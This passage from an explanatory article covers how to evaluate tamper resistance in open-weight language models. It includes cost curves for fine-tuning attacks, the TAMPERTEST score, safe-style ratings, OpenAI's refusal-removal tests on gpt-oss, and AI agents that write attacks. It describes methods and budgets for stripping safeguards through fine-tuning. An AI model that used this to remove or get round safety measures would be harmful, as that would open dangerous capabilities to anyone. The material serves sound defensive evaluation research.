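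$$(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row 51% of the time, and five times in a row 33% of the time. The chance that every run fails doesn't drop below 5% until the 14th run. An attacker with the same odds needs five runs on average to succeed. Three or five failed runs are therefore weak evidence of robustness when each run takes little compute.

Evaluators should also run the attack in a widely used training framework, because a bug in custom code can make a defense look strong. They should then test a second set of weights that computes the same function, for instance one with neighboring linear layers merged or rescaled. If only one version resists fine-tuning, the resistance depends on how the weights represent the function, which an attacker can change.

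Fine-tuning on harmless data and editing the model without training it help show whether the knowledge is still there. As in the unlearning experiments, recovering the knowledge is strong evidence that it remained in the model, but failing to recover it is only weak evidence that it was removed.

### Reading a cost curve

Plotting attack success against the attacker's total steps can often show whether a defense provides lasting resistance or only delay, which a single score after a fixed number of steps can't. The table compares two invented defenses, A and B, for the same model. Each row gives the success of the best attack found within a given number of steps, including those spent on failed trial runs, and the general ability of the model that attack produced. The original model's general ability is 60%.

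| Total steps | Undefended: attack success | A: attack success | A: ability | B: attack success | B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 4% | 60% | 4% | 60% |
| 300 | 80% | 6% | 59% | 5% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 80% | 76% | 58% | 7% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 80% | 58% | 9% | 58% |
| 10,000,000 | 80% | 80% | 58% | 71% | 57% |

An evaluator who stopped at 300 steps would report that A and B were equally good, but A fails by 3,000 steps. Although A made the attack roughly 30 times as expensive, it would still cost only $60 at the estimated two cents a step for the *Deep Ignorance* models. B holds for 100,000 steps and fails somewhere before ten million, which would cost $200,000 at the same price. Most attackers would find it cheaper to use a different model long before then.

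B should fail eventually, because any defense must fail against an attacker with unlimited means. A curve that stayed flat at every budget would more likely mean that the attack was broken. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the plot in image tests should extend until the attack reaches 100% success.

The ability column also helps readers avoid mistaking a broken model for a robust one. If B's ability had dropped to 26% by step 300, its low attack success would show only that training had wrecked the model. The defense might be designed to cause this, as in self-destructing models, or the first training steps might have been too large, as they seem to have been with TAR. Adding ordinary examples to the training data and making the first steps smaller would help distinguish these causes.

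Even a careful curve is only a lower bound on what attackers can do. A better attack can raise it, and it can only fall if some answers turn out to have been misjudged. Training steps are a suitable horizontal axis for a defense that slows training. But a model trained on filtered data resists because the attacker lacks documents, so its curve should also show how much text the attacker needed and what kind.

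### Reducing the curve to one number

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, compress such a curve into a single score. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety, $S(t)$, is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the product over the whole attack:

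$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the reported scores make sense only with it. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They multiply safety and capability at each moment so that a model can't earn credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

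Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defense against tampering, scored highest of eleven models at 0.358. Llama-3-8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training and 0.297 with representation rerouting, while an undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. TAR scored lowest at 0.145, or 0.161 according to the paper's text.

These small differences don't support a ranking of the defenses. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended Llama's score by 0.022, more than four times the advantage of latent adversarial training. The score also doesn't separate resistance to the attack from general ignorance. A model that correctly answers 70% of the biosecurity questions and 65% of the general ones gets $0.30 \times 0.65 = 0.195$, while one that guesses on every four-option question gets $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.188$.

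TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to produce valid answers. The capability term correctly kept the overall score low. But every attack used the same learning rate and optimizer and updated all the weights, so we can't tell from this test whether a gentler attack would have left a working model.

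### Claims with a rating

Qi and colleagues suggest a better way to report results, modeled on the ratings given to burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can ever open it. Because the attacker, tools and time are specified, anyone can tell when the safe has failed.

A comparable claim for a language model might cover an expert who fine-tunes with any optimizer and learning rate, with or without LoRA, on up to ten million tokens of published biology text, for 100,000 steps in total. The claim would fail if any resulting model scored above 35% on a fixed set of hazardous-knowledge questions while losing less than a tenth of its general ability. It would explicitly exclude edits made without training and attackers who already have the dangerous documents.

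Such a claim is narrow, but outsiders can prove it wrong. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the stated limits. An attack outside them can still show that the defense has little practical value. The claim should also rest on the worst result instead of an average.

A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but a downloaded model has no alarm, and an attacker can work on it for a year. One person who removes a model's safeguards can also give the result to everybody, while opening one safe doesn't open the others. A rating for model weights therefore has to compare the total cost of the cheapest successful attack with what the altered model would be worth to everyone who might use it.

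Developers are poorly placed to give their own defenses such ratings. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defenses, one re-tested earlier ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that outside teams had consistently undone leading safety-training and unlearning methods for language models within dozens of steps. Defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

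Casper and colleagues also note that researchers have tested little of the attack surface. Pruning a model, merging it with another or storing it at lower precision can weaken its safeguards, but researchers have not yet used these changes to attack tamper-resistant defenses. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever evaluation they choose.

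### Assuming that the safeguards fail

OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty with gpt-oss by assuming that attackers would remove the refusals and measuring how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough money to train a comparable model from scratch. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

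Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its abilities. After the biology training described earlier, the model scored one point above o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The version trained for cybersecurity also did worse than o3.

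OpenAI's o4-mini serves as a rough control for the company's data filter, because its pretraining data had about twice as much biology as the filtered model's. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, which then did about equally well on biology. The team concludes that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect, though the models differ in other ways.

This approach doesn't need to separate robust safeguards from masked ones, because if the worst version of a model is harmless enough, it doesn't matter how long the refusals last. But the evaluator still has to find that worst version, and a weak search makes the model look safer than it is. Attackers may also have better methods a year after release. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with unaltered open models, and acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do. Their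 finding that gpt-oss adds little extra risk is therefore probably conservative in that respect.

### What makes these tests hard

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes expensive. Five learning rates, three optimizers, two ways of training, three datasets and five seeds make 450 runs. At 1,000 steps each and two cents a step, that costs $9,000 for a model with about seven billion parameters. Testing a model 100 times larger might cost $900,000. Smarter searches need fewer runs, but Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows which settings an evaluation needs.

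Deciding what counts as a successful attack is a bigger problem. A program can check whether an image classifier labeled a cat as a truck, but Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models have much less clearly defined goals, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. An ideal test would compare a model's answers to realistic, dangerous questions with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

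Their substitute, the compliance rate multiplied by multiple-choice accuracy, can be far from the real share of requests that get a correct answer. If a model complies with half of all dangerous requests and can answer half of them correctly, the product is 25%, but the real share could be anywhere from zero, if the two halves don't overlap, to 50%, if they coincide.

Certificates would remove the need to trust any particular attack, but nobody has one for the weight changes that matter here. Even for images, Carlini and colleagues point out, certificates generally cover only a specific set of pictures. A useful proof for weights would have to cover every training procedure within a given budget. A proof about the training data might be more achievable, but a developer would have to show that no trace of the hazardous facts had reached the model.

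### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents could make thorough testing take much less human effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can break published defenses for image classifiers without human help. The task is easy to score because the classifier's accuracy on the agent's adversarial images shows whether the attack worked.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses presented as simplified exercises but only 37% of the real ones, which kept their original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code. These scores date from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, because models have improved greatly since then.

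More recent work invents new attacks instead of only applying known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models' inputs that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defense. The same approach could suit fine-tuning attacks, where much of the work is reading code, adjusting settings and looking at loss curves.

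Attackers can use these agents too. An agent that can adjust a learning rate and recover from a failed run makes up for much of an attacker's lack of skill, so anyone claiming that a defense resists unskilled attackers needs to specify which AI tools those attackers have.
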